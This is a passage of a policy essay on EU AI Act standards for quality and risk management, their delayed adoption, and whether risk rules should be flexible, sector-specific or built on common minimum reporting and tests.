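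The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard sets out how a provider should assign responsibilities, ensure that staff acquire the necessary skills, and handle data, suppliers, changes, incidents and complaints. It is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

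The October 2025 draft standard, reproduced with CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to suit very different companies. A provider can take its own size into account as long as it keeps the rigour the law requires. A medical-device maker can build the requirements into its existing quality system. A non-binding annex describes how to consult affected people about their rights.

The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was still a draft in the latest published information. The "pr" marks a European standard not yet adopted. Its May 2026 text, from CEN-CENELEC, covers the process from identifying hazards to acting on information from use. The draft requires management to have a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and the provider to keep a risk management plan and a file of its records. Unlike ISO 31000, it does not cover risks to the organisation itself.

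*Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, compares the new standard with ISO 14971, the usual risk standard for medical devices. ISO 14971 concentrates on physical safety, so a device maker will also have to decide when a risk of discrimination or to privacy is acceptable. VDE also credits the new standard with putting safe design first, and states that Article 9 does not rank the ways of reducing risk, which seems to overlook Article 9(5). But if an association that advises companies can read the article this way, it is useful for a standard to spell out the order.

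### How missing standards delayed the rules

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. They argue that keeping the August 2026 date risked significantly increasing companies' costs. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), published by Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of the responsible committee, gives a similar explanation.

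In July 2026, Danish Standards listed risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the subjects still open for public comment. The drafts on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission but were not yet open for comment. The new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready, so companies could again face a deadline without finished standards in December 2027.

The draft risk management standard specifies no acceptable levels of risk. A hiring firm that waits for the finished standard will learn which steps to follow, but will still have to decide how large a difference between men and women is acceptable.

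### The case for flexibility

A single test for all applications can miss the harm that matters in one of them. Suppose a general rule requires high-risk AI to be right 95% of the time. If 1 scan in 100 shows cancer, software that calls every scan clear would pass with 99% accuracy while missing every cancer. Measuring the share of cancers found would reveal the failure. But a similar measure would be of little use for a hiring tool, because nobody learns which rejected applicants would have done well.

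Examining every application in the same depth also wastes effort. If each of the 488 questions in the hiring checklist took half an hour, one person would need about six weeks to finish it. That is little work for a tool that screens a million people, but a lot for one that helps a single firm choose a few trainees a year. A company that spends those weeks on paperwork may have less time to run the test with changed names.

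Businesses have pressed for lighter requirements partly on these grounds. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and consultations with stakeholders revealed a need for simpler and clearer rules. Companies have an obvious interest in calling the rules burdensome, but duplicate tests add no protection. A maker of medical software, for example, learns nothing new about patients by filling in a second risk file for the same hazard.

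### The case against it

The same freedom lets companies judge their own risks acceptable, which Smuha and Yeung object to in Article 9. Setting criteria in advance helps less than it seems to, because a company could try its triage tool informally, find that it ranks 4% of critical patients too low, write down a limit of 5%, and then run the official test. The limit would predate that test, and the tool would probably pass. To prevent this, the written record would have to include the informal trials.

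Public promises do not solve the problem if a company can revise them. Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy may have been reasonable, but outsiders could do little about them.

Buyers also struggle to compare products when every company picks its own metric. Suppose one hiring vendor reports that changing the name on a CV altered the outcome 1% of the time, and another reports that women reached the shortlist at 90% of the rate for men. Both figures sound good and may be true, but an employer cannot tell from them which tool is fairer.

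An inspector can show that a company has no risk file, or that it chose its threshold after seeing the results. Proving that a 4% error rate is unlawful is much harder when the law requires only that somebody judge the remaining risk acceptable, because the inspector would have to argue about medicine or recruitment with the people who built the product.

Consumer and public-interest bodies have concentrated on making the rules clear and open. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, took part in the work on EN 18286 from the start and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The article is positive about the standard because it turns legal requirements into verifiable processes. An auditor can verify that a company consulted the people affected, but this doesn't show that the company then built a fair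 product.

There is also a dispute about who writes these rules. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed. Her request matters more when the law is flexible, because much of what companies do will then depend on choices made in standards committees.

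### Sector rules and minimum requirements

Separate rules for each sector would address several of these objections. A medical regulator can say which cancers a radiology device must find, require every maker to report the same figures, and understand the results. A banking regulator already knows how to check a forecast of loan defaults.

Some sectors have more existing law than others. If the EU relied on existing product law alone, it would regulate medical software well and hiring software hardly at all. Medical-device law also developed around physical safety, so a device maker could show that it protects patients from injury as well as the AI Act does and still have no equivalent to the Act's check for bias. The Commission should therefore compare requirements one at a time when it decides which ones providers may skip.

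Regulating AI by sector works least well for general-purpose models. The same model can rank job applicants at one company and assess loans at another, so two regulators might examine it without either testing its ability to find flaws in software. Someone has to assess the model as a whole, and sector regulators can then concentrate on the products built from it.

Minimum requirements are easier to combine with a general law. The law could require every provider to report the number of test cases, the error rate for each important group, the uncertainty in those rates and the date it set its limits. An employer or inspector could then see whether the provider of a hiring system had tested it on 50 people or 5,000, though the law would not specify what difference between groups is acceptable.

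The minimum could include a common test for products that do the same job. All vendors of hiring software might test it on the same set of paired CVs, in addition to running tests suited to their own product. An authority would need to keep the set secret and replace it regularly, or vendors would tune their tools to it. The authority would also have to choose which languages, jobs and groups to include, and the test would add no protection for any group left out.

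A busy company may do only the required minimum, so if the common test covers sex and ethnicity, the company may never discover that its tool rejects deaf applicants. Keeping the minimum short and requiring a further test based on each provider's own list of hazards would reduce that danger. The inspector would still have to judge whether the second test was adequate, but would at least have the common results for comparison.
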